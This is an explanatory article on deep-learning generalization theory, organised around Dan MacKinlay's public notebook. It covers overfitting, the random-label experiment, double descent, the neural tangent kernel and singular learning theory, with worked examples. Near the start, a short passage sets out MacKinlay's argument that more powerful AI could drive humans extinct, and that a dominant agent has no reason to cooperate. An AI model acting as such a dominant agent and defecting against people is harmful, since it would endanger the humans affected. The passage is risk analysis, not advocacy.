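# Dan MacKinlay's notebook on deep learning theory, scaling laws and overparameterization

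## MacKinlay, his notebook and the puzzle of generalization

Dan MacKinlay is a machine-learning researcher in Melbourne who keeps a public notebook of several hundred notes on subjects including statistics, neural networks and AI safety. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training gradually changes those values until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Trained networks usually do well on new examples too, which researchers call generalization. According to older statistical theory, many of them shouldn't. A group of MacKinlay's notes covers theories of why they generalize.

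MacKinlay gives his affiliation as CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, in an undated profile for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, but this may be out of date. One of the scripts he shares online has a CSIRO copyright line from 2024, but by December 2025 he had announced on his website that he had turned down a post he had pursued for a decade, and was offering AI-safety consulting from February 2026. He also answers questions on the forum LessWrong for the team setting up the Alignment Journal, a planned academic journal meant to connect the forum's researchers with the wider scientific community.

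MacKinlay says he cares about existential risk first because he wants to go on existing. His larger argument in the profile is evolutionary. He notes that more cognitively powerful organisms have reshaped ecosystems before, and argues that humans could die out like the large animals that disappeared when humans arrived. His own research interest in this area is game theory. He argues that people and powerful AI systems can find good equilibria if they meet repeatedly, whereas a dominant agent has no reason to cooperate in a single encounter. The standard theorems on repeated games do show that good equilibria are possible among patient players, but they show the same for bad ones. He regards this work as a complement to technical results such as singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory of models like neural networks, because game theory depends little on how an agent learns internally.

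### The notebook

On the front page, *Welcome to Dan’s brain*, MacKinlay calls the collection "a higgledy heap of half-finished notebooks and occasional polished essays". He revises the notes continually, and the list of entries has no dates. In some subtitles he promises future material, as in the note on statistical learning theory, which has a subtitle that starts with "Eventually including". The site is a folder of text files, around a million words in total, that a publishing program called Quarto turns into web pages. Tags connect notes on different subjects. For example, a note on scaling laws shares the tag "statmech", for statistical mechanics, with one on the origins of cooperation among learning agents.

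About a dozen entries are relevant to generalization. The central one, "Overparameterization in large models", covers networks with more parameters than they need to fit their training data. Others compare a network's parameters with the function it computes, treat learning as a problem in statistical physics, set out singular learning theory, count a network's effective degrees of freedom, or cover scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's performance to its size and data. The title "Interpolation and extrapolation in neural networks" may mislead a newcomer, because interpolation there means predicting at a point inside the region the training data span. In most of the literature on overparameterized models, and below, it means fitting every training example exactly.

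Most entries on the front page have a one-sentence summary in a mock-antique style, beginning "Wherein". A language model probably wrote these, since the summary for the note on China ends by describing its contents as "recorded in a clipped, impersonal chapter-heading register", which looks very much like a stray piece of a prompt. The summaries are therefore weak evidence of what MacKinlay thinks, and at least one contains a mistake. It describes double descent, in which error falls, rises and falls again as models grow, as a pattern in the training error, when it occurs in the error on new data. This account of his views is based on the front page, the profile and his forum comments, not on the full text of the notes. The account of the theories is based on the literature about them.

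### Training error and test error

A model f predicts an output y from an input x, and a loss function measures how wrong each prediction is. The training error is the average loss over the n examples used in training. Researchers estimate the expected loss on a new example from the same source by measuring the test error on data kept out of training. Isola (2024), in *NN Generalization*, a lecture at MIT, explains that training minimizes the empirical risk (the training error), while the goal is a small population risk (the expected loss). A model overfits when it lowers its training error by fitting chance patterns in the sample, which makes its predictions on other data worse.

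Fitting a polynomial shows how this happens. Suppose the true relation is y = x and each measurement is off by 0.5 in either direction. Five measurements at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 might be 0.5, 0.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 4.5. The best straight line through them is y = x + 0.1. It misses every point by about half a unit, but at x = 5 it predicts 5.1, close to the true value of 5. A polynomial of degree four has five coefficients, enough to pass through all five points exactly, so its training error is zero. But at x = 5 it predicts 20.5. Its errors are smaller within the range of the data, but at x = 0.5 it still predicts about −0.3 when the true value is 0.5.

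The errors in that sample alternate in sign, which is unkind to the polynomial, so it is fairer to average over every way the five errors could fall. For squared error the average splits into two parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the model's average prediction and the truth. Variance measures how much the prediction changes when the noise in the training data changes. When the model predicts a new noisy measurement, the error also includes the variance of that measurement's own noise, which no model can remove. The averages for the five-point example are as follows.

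| Degree of polynomial | Coefficients | Average training error | Bias² at x = 5 | Variance at x = 5 | Expected squared error at x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a constant) | 1 | 2.20 | 9 | 0.05 | 9.05 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.05 | 0 | 6.05 | 6.05 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 62.75 | 62.75 |

Training error falls steadily down the table, while the error at the new point falls once and then climbs steeply. This is the bias-variance tradeoff. A model that is too simple cannot express the pattern, one that is too flexible fits noise, and the best choice lies somewhere between. Statisticians built much of their practice on this tradeoff, including penalties for extra parameters.

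### Why large networks should have failed

If the table continued past five coefficients, we would expect terrible predictions. Once a model has more parameters than examples, infinitely many settings fit the data exactly, and according to the lecture notes *Rethinking Generalization*, the classical expectation is that such models overfit severely. Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk (2021) trace this expectation to standard textbooks in their survey *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?*. Training data are usually noisy, so a model that interpolates them, or fits them exactly, also fits the noise, which textbooks associated with poor predictions. Yet Dar and colleagues report that a wide range of interpolating models, including simple linear ones, perform well on new data.

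Learning theorists had a more careful version of the worry, one that does not rely on counting parameters. It asks how well a whole class of models could fit pure noise. Take n inputs, give each a label of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and find the model in the class that agrees best with the tosses. The average agreement, over many rounds of tossing, is the Rademacher complexity of the class:

Rad = E[ max over f of (1/n) Σ sᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

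Here sᵢ is the coin toss for input i, and f(xᵢ) is the model's answer, also +1 or −1. A class that can do nothing with noise scores near 0, and a class that can match any pattern of tosses scores 1. The payoff is a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training data, every model in the class satisfies

true error ≤ training error + Rad + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

When Rad is small, low training error ensures low error on new data. When Rad is close to 1, the bound exceeds 1 and tells us nothing, since no classifier can have an error rate above 100 percent. Cevher (2022), in *Mathematics of Data*, a lecture course at the Swiss institute EPFL, points out that such measures suggest large networks will overfit, but in practice simple training algorithms take those networks to zero training error and low test error.

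### The random-label experiment

The classical account could have survived if large networks had less capacity than they seem to, perhaps because the architecture or the training algorithm could only reach functions that respect the structure of natural images. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017).

They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training images in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. They replaced every image's label with one drawn at random from the ten. Then they trained ordinary image-recognition networks on the relabeled images, using the same architectures, optimizer and settings as before. One of these networks, a small version of Google's Inception, had about 1.6 million parameters, or about 33 per training image.

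On the true labels this network reached 100 percent accuracy in training and 89 percent on test images. On the random labels it also reached 100 percent in training, but its test accuracy was about 10 percent, the same as guessing among ten classes, because random labels contain nothing to generalize from. The perfect training score is surprising because it means that a network that works well on real images can also memorize 50,000 arbitrary labels for them, with only modestly longer training.

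Zhang and colleagues also scrambled the pixels of each image, and then replaced the images with random noise, and the networks still fitted the training set perfectly. When they randomized only a fraction of the labels, test error rose steadily with that fraction, so the networks were learning the remaining signal while memorizing the noise. On ImageNet, with over a million images in 1,000 categories, a full-size Inception network fitted random labels with about 95 percent training accuracy. The paper also has a short proof that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labelling of n inputs that have d numbers each.

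Storing the labels takes little memory. A random choice among ten classes carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so all 50,000 labels take roughly 166,000 bits. According to the front page's summary of MacKinlay's note on memorization, models store roughly 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter. At the lower rate, 1.6 million parameters would hold over three million bits, around twenty times what the task needs. The comparison is rough, since the rate may not apply to every kind of network, but the margin is wide.

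### What the experiment rules out

Capacity is a property of the network and its training procedure, independent of the data. Zhang and colleagues held both fixed and replaced the true labels with random ones, and test accuracy fell from 89 percent to 10, so capacity cannot explain the difference. The same argument rules out any useful guarantee based only on the class of functions the network can reach. Such a guarantee must also hold for the run on random labels, so it must allow for 90 percent error, which makes it uninformative about the run on true labels. The experiment comes close to measuring Rademacher complexity directly, and the result is close to the maximum.

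A common explanation is regularization, meaning any device that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. In *Thinking about statistical modeling, overfitting, and generalization error* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, a reader named Allister Bernard says he had assumed this, but that Zhang and colleagues showed it to be highly unlikely. He is about right for explicit regularization. When Zhang and colleagues switched off both the penalty on large parameters and the random cropping of images, test accuracy on the true labels fell only from 89 to 86 percent. But Bernard goes too far by including implicit regularization, the tendency of the training algorithm itself to settle on some solutions rather than others. The experiment doesn't rule that out, and Zhang and colleagues discuss it as a possible explanation.

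How much of classical theory falls with capacity is a matter of dispute. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), from New York University, defends the position that long-standing tools handle these cases well, provided they judge the particular solution and not the whole class. The simplest such tool gives every possible function h a weight P(h) before seeing the labels, with the weights adding up to 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

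true error of h ≤ training error of h + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

If short descriptions get large weights, a simple solution has a strong guarantee however many complicated ones the network could have reached. On CIFAR-10, a function that reproduces 50,000 random labels typically needs at least 166,000 bits to describe, which makes the square root about 1.07 and the guarantee empty, as it should be for random labels. A function describable in 5,000 bits would have a true error at most 19 percentage points above its training error. This seems a good answer to the claim that generalization defies theory, but it does not explain why training on real images should end at a function with a short description, which is what most people mean by the puzzle. Isola's lecture treats that as a question about inductive biases, the built-in tendencies of a network to favor some solutions over others.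 *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* (Martin and Mahoney, 2017) responds to the worst-case character of capacity theory by returning to the statistical mechanics of neural networks.

*Current Neural Networks Are Not Overparametrized* (2025), an essay on the blog beren.io, points out that whether a large network is overparameterized depends on how much data it is trained on, and that essentially no network in real-world use now has more parameters than data points. The small Inception network had 33 parameters per image, but a modern language model typically sees many more pieces of text than it has parameters, and it cannot memorize them all. The random-label result is less of a puzzle for such models than it was for the image classifiers of 2017. The basic question still applies to them, and Pleiss (2025), in *Neural Network Generalization*, still introduces it to students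 as a major question that explaining how training works does not answer.

Polynomials with many coefficients can predict better than the five-point table suggests. Cevher shows a degree-200 polynomial fitted to a small set of samples. It has far more coefficients than there are points, yet it matches the data and predicts well, which is called benign overfitting. Only one degree-four curve passes through the five points in the earlier example. With 201 coefficients, infinitely many curves fit the samples, some wild and some smooth, and how well the result predicts depends on which one the fitting procedure picks.

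## Double descent and the neural tangent kernel

The equation θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 5 describes about the smallest possible overparameterized model, with two parameters and one training example, whose input is (1, 2) and target is 5. Infinitely many pairs solve it, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (−1, 3). Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, repeatedly moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For the loss ½(θ₁ + 2θ₂ − 5)², that direction is always a multiple of (1, 2). Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the first step reaches (0.5, 1), the second reaches (0.75, 1.5), and each later step halves the remaining error, so the parameters converge to (1, 2).

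That is the exact solution with the smallest norm, or distance from zero. Its norm is √5, or about 2.24, against 3.16 for (3, 1) and 5 for (5, 0). The loss has no term that favors small parameters. Training reaches this solution because it starts at zero and each step can only go in directions present in the data, an effect called implicit regularization. If it starts from (3, 0) instead, the same procedure ends at (3.4, 0.8), the solution nearest to (3, 0). For many examples, with inputs as the rows of a matrix X and targets y, Meilă (2022) proves in *Wide multilayer networks and the Neural Tangent Kernel (NTK)* that gradient descent from zero arrives at θ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, again the smallest-norm exact fit.

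### Double descent in linear regression

This rule is enough to produce double descent without any neural network. Suppose there are n = 100 examples, each with p features that are independent standard normal numbers (isotropic, so no direction varies more than another). The target is a linear function of the features, with coefficients β, plus noise of variance σ². For p below n, fit by ordinary least squares, and for p above n, take the smallest-norm exact fit. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derive the exact expected error. The part that comes from fitting the noise is

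σ² p / (n − p − 1) for p ≤ n − 2

σ² n / (p − n − 1) for p ≥ n + 2

and it is infinite in between. Past the threshold there is also a bias term, ‖β‖²(1 − n/p), if the p features include everything that matters.

| Features p | Noise contribution | Share of the signal lost (1 − n/p) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02σ² | 0 |
| 90 | 10σ² | 0 |
| 110 | 11.1σ² | 0.09 |
| 200 | 1.01σ² | 0.50 |
| 1000 | 0.11σ² | 0.90 |

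The noise does the most damage near p = n because the model there has barely enough freedom to fit the data. Some combinations of the training inputs nearly cancel, and matching the noise along them takes very large coefficients. With 1,000 features, many sets of coefficients can fit the same noise, and the smallest-norm fit spreads it over many tiny coefficients whose effects on a new input mostly cancel.

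The drawback is the bias, shown in the last column. The smallest-norm fit lies in the space that the 100 training inputs span, and a random 100-dimensional subspace of a 1,000-dimensional space captures on average only a tenth of the squared length of β. With a strong signal, say ‖β‖² = 25σ², this bias reverses the second descent. The total of noise and bias falls from its peak to about 9σ² near p = 126, then climbs to 22.6σ² at p = 1000. The model with 50 features has a lower total than any of these if those 50 carry the whole signal.

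Bigger models predict better when the extra features carry signal. Belkin, Hsu and Xu show this with 40 examples and 100 weak features added in random order, where the true coefficients have ‖β‖² = 1 and the noise variance is σ² = 1/25. Any signal in the omitted features acts as extra noise. By their formula, the error is 1.04 with no features, 3.2 with 30, infinite around 40, 1.57 with 60 and 0.67, its lowest value, with all 100. If someone who already knows which features matter adds the best ones first, the error is lowest when the number of features is at most the number of examples, as in the textbooks.

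Test error peaks where p and n are close, so adding data can raise it by moving n closer to p. In *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019), Preetum Nakkiran holds the number of features fixed and varies the sample size. With 100 features, going from 50 examples to 90 raises the noise contribution from 1.02σ² to 10σ². But Hastie and colleagues showed that an optimally tuned penalty on the squared size of the coefficients removes the double-descent shape from linear regression.

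### When overfitting is benign

Overfitting is benign when a model fits the noise exactly and still predicts almost as well as if it hadn't. This can't happen in the isotropic case, because making p large enough to dilute the noise also dilutes the signal. In 2020 Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler found conditions for benign overfitting in linear regression, based on the variance of the inputs along each direction. Roughly, the number of high-variance directions must be small compared with n. The remaining directions must number far more than n and have similarly low variances, which add up to little compared with n times the variance of the strongest direction. The signal should lie mainly along the high-variance directions.

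For example, take 100 training examples with ten features of variance 1 that carry the signal, and 100,000 irrelevant features of variance 0.00001 each. The irrelevant features give each training example a nearly separate direction in which the fit can store that example's noise. The smallest-norm fit passes through all 100 noisy targets and shrinks the ten useful coefficients by about 1 percent. Noise adds about 0.11σ² to its test error, of which the irrelevant features account for less than 0.001σ². Noise also adds about 0.11σ² to the test error of an ordinary regression on the ten useful features alone, which doesn't fit the noise exactly.

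### The experiments on neural networks

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. Their simplest experiment used random features, in effect a two-layer network whose first layer stays at its random starting values. They fitted this model to 10,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. With 10,000 features, just enough to fit every image, the classifier had no predictive ability. With more features, its error dropped below that of the best small model, and the infinite-feature version did best. The norm of the coefficients peaked at the same number of features as the error and then fell, as the linear theory predicts. In a one-dimensional demonstration with ten data points, increasing the random features from 40 to 4,000 cut the scaled norm from about 695 to 159 and made the fitted curve visibly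 smoother.

They then trained all the weights of networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST images in ten classes. A network must match ten output numbers per image, so they expected the threshold at 4,000 × 10 = 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units, and test error peaked there. The design is awkward because the training procedure changed exactly where the curve turned. Below the threshold they started each network from the trained weights of a smaller one, and above it they started from random weights. When they used random starts throughout, the results were much noisier, but the double descent was still discernible.

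Belkin and colleagues applied the same multiplication to ImageNet, which has about a million images and a thousand classes, and estimated that fitting it may take a billion parameters. They concluded that the classical U-shaped curve describes many ImageNet models better than double descent does. Their estimate looks too high for classification, where the correct class only needs to have the largest output. In the random-label experiment, an Inception network with a few tens of millions of parameters came close to memorizing ImageNet.

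Later in 2019 Nakkiran and colleagues looked for the effect in networks closer to those in practical use. In one experiment, described in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024), they made 15 percent of the CIFAR-10 training labels wrong and trained ResNet18 image classifiers for up to 4,000 passes through the data. As they widened the network up to 64 channels, test error fell, rose and fell again. It did the same when they trained one large network for longer. To cover both cases, they defined the effective complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no training error. Test error peaks when that number is close to the size of the training set.

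*On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) reports that Nakkiran and colleagues found double descent most prominent with added label noise, and weaker when training stopped early. Both findings fit the linear formulas, where the peak is proportional to the noise and a mild penalty flattens it.

### The neural tangent kernel

So far the smallest-norm argument covers only models that are linear in their parameters, and neural networks aren't. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler found a way around this in 2018. Let f(x; θ) be the network's output and θ₀ its starting parameters. For small changes in the parameters,

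f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

where ∇f is the gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes with each parameter. As *Understanding the Neural Tangent Kernel* points out, the right-hand side is just a linear model whose features are the entries of that gradient. The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, is the inner product of two such lists:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

If K(x, x′) is large, a training step that changes the output at x also changes it a lot at x′.

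Now train on n examples with squared loss, in steps so small that time is effectively continuous. Let r be the list of the n training errors f(xᵢ) − yᵢ. The parameters move at the rate −Σ rᵢ ∇f(xᵢ), and multiplying by the gradient at each training input gives

dr/dt = −K r, so r(t) = e^(−Kt) r(0)

where K is now the n × n table of kernel values between training inputs. Each eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors that keeps its shape as it shrinks, and its eigenvalue κ sets the speed, since the pattern decays as e^(−κt). Take two training inputs with K(x, x) = 1 for each and K(x, x′) = 0.8 between them. The error they have in common decays with κ = 1.8, and the difference between their errors with κ = 0.2. By t = 5 the common part has all but vanished, while 37 percent of the difference remains. Stopping early therefore leaves the patterns with small eigenvalues, which often contain much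 of the noise, mostly unfitted.

These equations no longer contain the parameters. K has one row per training example, whether the network has a thousand parameters or a billion, and it describes how the outputs change. Some entries in MacKinlay's notebook contrast this function-space view with the view through parameters. *NTK kernel ridge regression demo*, a reading note on the 2018 paper, gives the reason for adopting the function-space view: the loss is a simple bowl as a function of the outputs but a very irregular surface as a function of the parameters.

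The approximation is useful only if the parameters stay near their starting values, and in very wide networks they do. In a network with one hidden layer of m units, f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aⱼ s(wⱼ · x), where s is a fixed nonlinear function, each unit contributes about 1/√m to the output. When all m units move together, each weight vector wⱼ only has to move by about 1/√m to change the output by a fixed amount. As m grows, individual weights hardly move, and K, an average over the units, approaches a value that depends only on the architecture and the distribution of starting weights. RBC Borealis, a Canadian bank's research institute, notes that one can then compute the predictions of an infinitely wide network without training it.

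Running the equations to the end, with a starting output of zero, gives

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y

where k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the training inputs. This is Meilă's smallest-norm solution again, with gradients as the features. Among all parameter changes that fit the data exactly in the linearized network, gradient descent finds the smallest. In the two-parameter example, the gradient is (1, 2), K is the single number 5, and the formula returns (1, 2). So in this limit, whether a very wide network overfits benignly depends on its kernel, in much the way that it depends on the input variances in linear regression.

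### What the kernel limit leaves out

The main objection is that a network in this limit does not learn features. If every wⱼ moves by only 1/√m, each hidden unit responds to an input after training almost exactly as it did before, and only the weighted sum of the responses changes. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Andrew Gordon Wilson gives the example of predicting the angle of a face in a photograph. Two faces at the same angle can differ greatly pixel by pixel, but a trained network represents them similarly because it has learned which differences to ignore. A kernel fixed before training cannot learn this from the data. In this limit, pretraining on one task also could not improve a network's internal representation for another, although much of modern machine learning relies on this.

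Comparisons on image data partly support the objection. These kernel methods do better than fully connected networks of finite width, so a fixed kernel isn't always a handicap, but they do worse than finite convolutional networks. Large step sizes and weight decay, both common in practice, also make finite networks behave differently from the kernel methods.

Defenders of infinite-width theory reply that the missing features result from one choice of scaling. The mean-field scaling replaces 1/√m with 1/m in front of the sum and raises the step size in proportion to m. However wide the network is, each unit's weights must then move by a fixed amount before the output changes appreciably, because each unit contributes so little. As a result, the hidden responses and the kernel both change during training. Pehlevan and Bordelon (2023), in *Lecture Notes on Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Networks*,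 derive suitable scalings from three requirements: the inputs to hidden units start at a moderate size, predictions change at a moderate rate, and features change at a moderate rate. A related scheme for deep networks, μP, has the practical benefit that networks of different widths train in similar ways. The Kempner Institute's *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks* demonstrates this and shows that it does not hold under the NTK scaling.

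This seems a good but limited reply. The kernel now depends on the whole course of training, so we lose the one-line formula for the final function, and with it the guarantee of a smallest-norm solution.

### Wilson's argument

Wilson agrees that feature learning sets neural networks apart, though it is not unique to them, but he argues that the other phenomena do not. He uses the example of a very high-degree polynomial with a penalty Σ γʲwⱼ² on its coefficients, where γ is greater than 1, which penalizes higher powers of x more heavily. A 150th-degree version fits simple data with a simple curve, and it can also fit pure noise exactly. He calls this preference for simpler curves a soft inductive bias because it doesn't rule out any solutions. A Gaussian process, a much older kind of model, reproduces the results of the experiment in which Zhang and colleagues randomized some of the CIFAR-10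 labels. It fits every label, and its test error rises steadily as the share of altered labels grows. Double descent dates back at least to work by Manfred Opper and colleagues in 1989.

He argues that the bounds based on description length cover all this. They can guarantee, with 95 percent confidence, that a network with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6 percent on CIFAR-10. Larger networks often compress to smaller files after training, so the bounds can get tighter as networks grow.

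On the other side, Zhang and colleagues republished their random-label paper in 2021 with the word "still" added to its title, and Bartlett and colleagues called benign overfitting one of the key mysteries deep learning had uncovered. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) questions the practical relevance of double descent. The effect depends on measuring complexity by the number of parameters, and it generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models. Yet the paper also credits double descent with a key role in making researchers re-examine their field's core principles, which is in tension with Wilson's claim that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalization.

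Wilson is clearly right that these effects are not unique to neural networks. Belkin and colleagues reported double descent in random forests in the paper that named it. Wilson's claim about rethinking generalization is weaker, because he calls it an open question why larger networks end up more compressible.

MacKinlay himself suggests that solutions which generalize well take up far more of the parameter space than those which don't, so almost any search will find them. He cites Chiang and colleagues, who drew parameters at random until a network fitted its training data, and got test results competitive with those of normal training. This is compatible with the idea that gradient descent supplies the preference for simple solutions. For example, if we draw θ₁ and θ₂ from a standard normal distribution and keep only the pairs that satisfy θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 5, the remaining pairs are centred on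 the smallest-norm solution, (1, 2), with a standard deviation of 1 along the line. Gradient descent from zero reaches (1, 2) exactly.

Wilson measures how much of the space a solution takes up with effective dimensionality, Σ κᵢ/(κᵢ + α), where the κᵢ are now the curvatures of the loss in different directions and α is a constant. It roughly counts the directions in which the data constrain the parameters. In his examples it rises up to the interpolation threshold and then falls along with the test error. But in his linear example every feature is a noisy copy of the target, so each new one helps. With the isotropic features of the table above, α = 1 and the loss averaged over examples, effective dimensionality rises from about 38 at p = 100 to about 90 at p = 1000, while the noise contribution falls sharply. Effective dimensionality also depends on units. Writing θ₁ as 10u multiplies the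 curvature in that direction by 100 but leaves every possible prediction unchanged. The learning coefficient of singular learning theory does not have this defect.

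## Statistical physics and singular learning theory

The molecules in a liter of gas can be arranged in an enormous number of ways that give the same temperature and pressure. Physicists call each complete arrangement a microstate, and all the arrangements with the same temperature and pressure a macrostate. *My impression of singular learning theory* treats each complete setting of a neural network's parameters as a microstate and the function the network computes as the macrostate, since many settings give the same function.

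At temperature T, a physical system is in a microstate of energy E with probability proportional to e^(−E/T). A Bayesian learner starts with a prior distribution over parameter settings and multiplies each setting's prior probability by the probability that setting gives to the observed data. Rescaling the result gives the posterior, the learner's distribution over settings given the data. If the loss L is minus the logarithm of the probability of the data, averaged over the n examples, the multiplier is e^(−nL). Loss therefore corresponds to energy and n to 1/T, so adding data is like cooling the system.

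To get the probability of a function, we add up all the settings that compute it. If they make up a fraction V of the prior, the total is proportional to V e^(−nL). Minus the logarithm of that is the free energy:

free energy = nL − log V

The function with the lowest free energy is the most probable. A function can have low free energy because it fits the data well or because many parameter settings compute it. Suppose function A has a loss of 0.10 and one setting in a thousand computes it. Function B has a loss of 0.05, but only one setting in a million computes it. With 100 examples, the free energies are 16.9 for A and 18.8 for B, so A is about seven times as probable. With 200 examples, they are 26.9 and 23.8, so B is about 22 times as probable. Physicists were applying such methods to neural networks by the 1980s, though Sandbrink, Sarao Mannelli and Krzakala (2026), in *Thinking of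 Neural Networks Like a Physicist*, still describe the approach as emerging.

### Watanabe's formula

Real parameters vary continuously, and a setting doesn't have to match the best function exactly. An excess loss below 1/n adds less than 1 to nL, so n examples can barely distinguish such a setting from the best one. What matters is therefore the volume of settings whose excess loss is below ε = 1/n, and how fast that volume shrinks as n grows. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, give the general law for small ε:

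V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient and m is its multiplicity. Setting ε = 1/n and taking minus the logarithm gives the formula that Sumio Watanabe proved for the free energy F:

F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

It leaves out terms that do not grow with n, including most of the influence of the prior.

In a regular model, every small change of the parameters changes the function, and the excess loss near the best setting is roughly a sum of squares. With d parameters, the settings with excess loss below ε roughly fill a ball of radius √ε, whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and m = 1. For a regular model with two parameters, λ = 1, and the complexity term λ log n is about 9.2 at n = 10,000.

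A network with a single linear hidden unit computes w₁w₂x. If the correct output is always zero and the inputs have variance 1, the excess squared-error loss is w₁²w₂². It is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the best settings form two lines that cross at the origin. The crossing is a singularity, a point where the set of best settings is not a smooth curve. For this model λ = 1/2 and m = 2, and the penalty is 4.6 − 2.2 = 2.4. With both parameters between −1 and 1, about 5.6 percent of settings have an excess loss below 1/10,000, compared with 0.008 percent when the excess loss is w₁² + w₂².

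The penalty also depends on what the network has to learn. If the correct output is x instead of zero, the excess loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)², which vanishes along a smooth curve. Then λ = 1/2 and m = 1, and the penalty for the same network is 4.6. Unlike effective dimensionality, λ doesn't depend on units, because rescaling a parameter multiplies every volume by the same constant and doesn't change the exponent.

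### How a large network can be simple

Suppose a hidden unit has 1,000 incoming weights and one outgoing weight, which is zero. The unit has no effect on the output, whatever its incoming weights are. It adds at most 1/2 to λ, whereas 1,001 parameters in a regular model would add 500.5. A network with many such units can have a vast number of parameters and a small λ, which is why *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* treats λ as the effective dimension. (RLCT, the real log canonical threshold, is its name in algebraic geometry.)

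In many networks, one can double a unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones without changing the network's output. This redundancy exists at nearly every setting of the weights, so it can't explain why learning ends at one solution and not another. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet, a mathematician who has done much to bring the theory into deep learning, distinguishes these generic symmetries from degeneracy specific to particular solutions.

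According to *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient*, curvature alone limits λ. If the loss curves in d₁ of a network's d directions, λ lies between d₁/2 and d₁/2 + (d − d₁)/4. For a million parameters and 10,000 curved directions, λ is between 5,000 and 252,500, compared with 500,000 for a regular model of the same size. The range is wide because the loss may rise as a fourth power in one flat direction and not at all in another.

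A low λ also matters for prediction and compression. The Bayesian learner's expected excess loss on a new example is roughly λ/n, the rate at which λ log n grows as examples arrive. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) extends the description-length principle to singular models and proves that there is a code for the data whose overhead depends on the local learning coefficient. This result gives a geometric interpretation of Wilson's observation about compressible networks.

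Because nL grows faster than λ log n, the balance shifts toward accuracy as data accumulate, and the shift can be abrupt. For example, a simple solution might have loss 0.50 and λ = 5, and a complex one loss 0.49 and λ = 20, both with m = 1. If we ignore the constant terms, the simple solution is about 25 times as probable at 14,000 examples, but the complex one is about 300 times as probable at 15,000. These jumps resemble phase transitions, such as water freezing.

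### Measuring λ during training

In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) complained that the theory had made little headway among deep learning researchers. One obstacle was that nobody could calculate λ for a network of useful size. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2025) defined λ around a single trained setting w* and estimated it by sampling. They applied their method to linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, and to image networks and transformers, the architecture behind language models.

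The estimate comes from a random walk. Starting at w*, a sampler takes noisy steps that tend downhill, with a tether that keeps it nearby, and records the loss along the way:

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss on the walk − loss at w*)

The constant β, usually 1/log n, sets how far the sampler can climb. Where the surroundings are flat in many directions, the sampler can wander without raising the loss much, so the estimate is low. In a regular model the average rise in loss is d/(2nβ), so the formula returns d/2, the correct value.

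In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) apply this estimator to an agent that learns by trial and error. They first prove a version of Watanabe's formula in which regret, the gap between the best possible expected reward and the agent's own, replaces the loss. This version predicts that training should move from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret.

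Their agent moves around a grid and earns reward for reaching a piece of cheese by a short path. In about a third of the episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in the rest it can be anywhere. The agent went through three phases. At first it moved up and left with equal probability. Then it headed for the top-left region in a fixed way, passing through the cheese where it could. Finally it went straight to the cheese. At each change of phase, regret dropped sharply and the estimated λ rose sharply.

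The order of the policies fits the theory, but this is a fairly weak test. Almost any sensible measure of complexity would rise when an agent goes from ignoring the cheese to using its position. The predictions are also qualitative, so they don't specify the training step at which each change should occur.

Hoogland and colleagues had earlier tracked λ in a language model with about 3 million parameters, trained on ordinary text. They divided training into five stages at the plateaus of the estimated λ, without looking at what the model could do. Most of the stages matched recognizable changes in the model. It first learned which token (a word or piece of a word) tends to follow which, then learned common longer phrases, and then built a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. Independent training runs gave similar stages. In a second,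 smaller transformer trained on regression problems, λ showed clear stage boundaries that standard measures of curvature did not.

This seems better evidence that λ measures something real, since the stages were identified from λ alone. It gives less support to the idea that training moves from simple to complex solutions, because the estimate of λ fell in some stages. Hoogland and colleagues allow for other dynamics, in which the smaller terms of the formula also matter.

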